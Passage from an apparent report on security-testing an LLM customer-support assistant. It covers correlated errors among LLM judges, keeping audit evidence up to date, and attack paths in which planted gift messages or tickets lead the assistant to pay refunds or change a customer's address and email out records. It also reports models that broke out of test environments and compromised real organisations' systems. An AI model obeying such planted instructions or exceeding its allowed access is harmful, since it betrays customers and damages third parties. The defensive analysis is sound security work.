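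An outsider can still send a cheap gift with instructions in the message. When the recipient asks about an order, the assistant looks up the account, reads the message and may pay a refund. The path list, test results, repair record and buyer's report all record path B as closed because they all started from the same list. A buyer could easily mistake them for four separate confirmations.

The shop can reduce this risk by holding back part of the testing budget for people who haven't seen the list. Their results also allow a rough estimate of what everyone has missed. If the analysts find $n_1$ real paths, the uninformed testers find $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both sets, the estimated total is

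$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The analysts found 12 paths and the testers found six, with four in common, which gives an estimated total of 18. Together the two groups found 14, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the groups find paths independently, while both tend to find the easy ones. If the testers had received the analysts' list beforehand, the overlap could not be used to estimate the total.

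Using one model throughout the programme makes the problem worse. A model that treats gift messages as harmless data may leave them out of the graph and write no attacks that use them. If it later judges a session in which the assistant read a gift message and paid a refund, it may not flag the session.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this with a formula from reliability engineering. Suppose $k$ reviewers share a model. With probability $\gamma$, something they share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability $q$. The chance that the fault escapes them all is

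$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.10 and $q$ is 0.30, one reviewer misses the fault 37% of the time and all three of three reviewers miss it 12% of the time. Even with a hundred reviewers, the chance that all miss it is still 10%. At that point, adding a reviewer that works differently helps more than adding any number of copies of the same one.

Different reviewers can still miss the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Checking the refund ledger avoids much of this difficulty because it only requires comparing payments with approvals.

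### Nine judges that make the same mistakes

Testers often ask several models to judge a result, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

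| Measure | Nine judges | If their errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | About 94% |
| Pairs that all nine got wrong | 51 | Fewer than 1 |
| Error rate when all nine gave the same answer | 9.1% | About 0.02% |

The nine judge models provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best judge outscored the panel, although identifying that judge requires the correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

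Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was 0.39 for models from different families and about 0.44 for models from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. These results weaken the case for Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which gives an auditor a higher score for using a different model family. A different family may still offer other benefits, such as separate tools and hosting, but these results give a buyer little reason to expect independent errors.

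None of Kohli's tasks involved security. Some "errors" were on pairs where people disagreed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 judges even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

For path A, the shop can avoid the issue by checking the test mailbox. If it needs models to judge whether replies are abusive or dangerous, people should check a random sample of the verdicts, including some on which every model agreed, because reviewing only the disputed cases would miss the mistakes that all the models share.

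### When old results stop applying

A change to the model, prompt, documents, tools or permissions can make some of an assessment's results out of date. The evidence record for path A listed a few changes that would invalidate it, but someone still has to notice such a change and stop using the old results.

*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop people from relying on expired results. Its example is RepoAudit, an LLM-based program that looks for bugs before a developer's change enters the main code. The proposed system stores each RepoAudit result with a fingerprint of the conditions that produced it, including the model, the provider's route to it, the code repository, the prompt and the program that validates findings.

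The system arranges claims in a tree, with the overall claim at the top, narrower objectives and risks below it, and individual tests at the bottom. A test result counts only if its fingerprint matches the current conditions. If a required result is missing or doesn't match, the verdict becomes "inconclusive", and the organisation either blocks the change or lets it through as a recorded exception, depending on its policy.

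Lupo and colleagues keep the policy that sets the pass mark separate from the evidence, so if managers raise the mark, the system can recalculate the verdict without running RepoAudit again. In one check, a stricter policy changed "pass with exceptions" to "fail". When the team switched RepoAudit from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the system set aside the old model's results and returned "inconclusive".

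The experiment measured only how fast the system updates a verdict. An update took about 1.1 milliseconds for one set of conditions and at most 1.62 seconds for 1,000 sets, against a limit of five seconds. These times exclude the RepoAudit runs, and the team did not evaluate whether RepoAudit's findings were accurate. Although the update is quick, a supplier that gets an "inconclusive" verdict on the support assistant still has to run several hundred sessions. A supplier with a release due may prefer to record an exception, and if that happens every week, the gate does little good.

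A fingerprint also can't detect a change that nobody can observe. Lupo and colleagues warn that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. The shop's supplier could run the same small set of sessions every day and investigate any shift in the results, although a small set would reveal only large changes.

### Adding one tool to the support assistant

Suppose the supplier has the evidence for release 4.2, in which the email code accepts only the customer's registered address. The supplier then adds a tool that lets the assistant change that address. An outsider can now plant a ticket instructing the model to replace the registered address with the outsider's, look up the account and send the record. The email code would accept the request because the outsider's address is now the registered one.

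| Result for release 4.2 | Status after the change | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| List of attack paths | Incomplete | Look for paths through every combination that includes the new tool |
| How often the search returns the planted ticket | Still valid if the search, its queries and the documents are the same | None |
| Model requested a forbidden email in 12 of 200 sessions | Out of date, because the model now also reads the new tool's description | Repeat the sessions |
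| Email code refused all 40 forbidden requests | Still true, but no longer enough | Change the address first, then request the email |
| No successful attacks in 200 sessions or 300 adaptive attempts | Out of date | Write tickets that use the new tool, and run a new adaptive attack |
| 91 of 100 ordinary tasks completed | Out of date | Repeat them and add some address changes |
| Claim that a ticket can't send records to an outsider | Unsupported | Withdraw it until the new tests are finished |

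Adding a fifth tool doubles the number of possible combinations from 16 to 32, and all 16 new ones include that tool. The analysts can concentrate on those.

Replaying the old tickets would probably show no successful attacks even while the new path stayed open, because the tickets contain requests to email an unregistered address, which the code would still refuse. Snyk's plan to turn confirmed attacks into automatic checks has the same weakness. Such checks are good at detecting the return of an old flaw, but someone still has to look for new paths.

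Lupo and colleagues' method would help only if the fingerprint included the assistant's tools and permissions, which are not among the conditions they list for RepoAudit. Including the document store is harder, because if every new ticket changed the fingerprint, the evidence would expire many times a day. The supplier could instead tie each result to the conditions it depends on, so that a new ticket affects the retrieval rate but leaves the direct tests of the email code valid. Someone would have to work out those dependencies, and a mistake could keep an expired result in use.

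The supplier could also repair the new path by requiring the customer to confirm any change through a link sent to the old address. The direct tests should then include an attempt to change the address without that confirmation.

### When a test reaches the wrong system

Security tests can themselves cause damage. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found that its models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the review covered more than 141,000 runs. The models were meant to solve practice hacking exercises, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet.

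Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a configuration error by Irregular gave a Muse Spark model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's system. Irregular described it as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and said no model had escaped from a sandbox. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the agent found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

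These tests measured what the models could do, so they don't indicate how often an assessment of an ordinary application goes wrong. They do show that agreeing on scope offers little protection if nobody checks the connection. Before any attack starts, the testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The contract should name the person responsible for this check, especially when one company writes the tests and another runs them.

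A combined programme can automatically turn a path on a graph into an attack, so it needs particular care over which targets it attacks. If the support assistant looks up parcels through a courier's website, the courier will appear on the graph, but the shop has no right to authorise an attack on it. As dos Santos proposes, the software that runs the tests should refuse any target outside its signed permission, even one the analysts have just added to the graph.

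Complete isolation makes a test less realistic, and a source told Gold that some test environments allow limited internet access to imitate real threats. The shop could leave its mail service on but restrict it to the testers' mailbox, and send refunds to a dummy account. After the test, someone has to delete the planted tickets from any data store that real customers can search.
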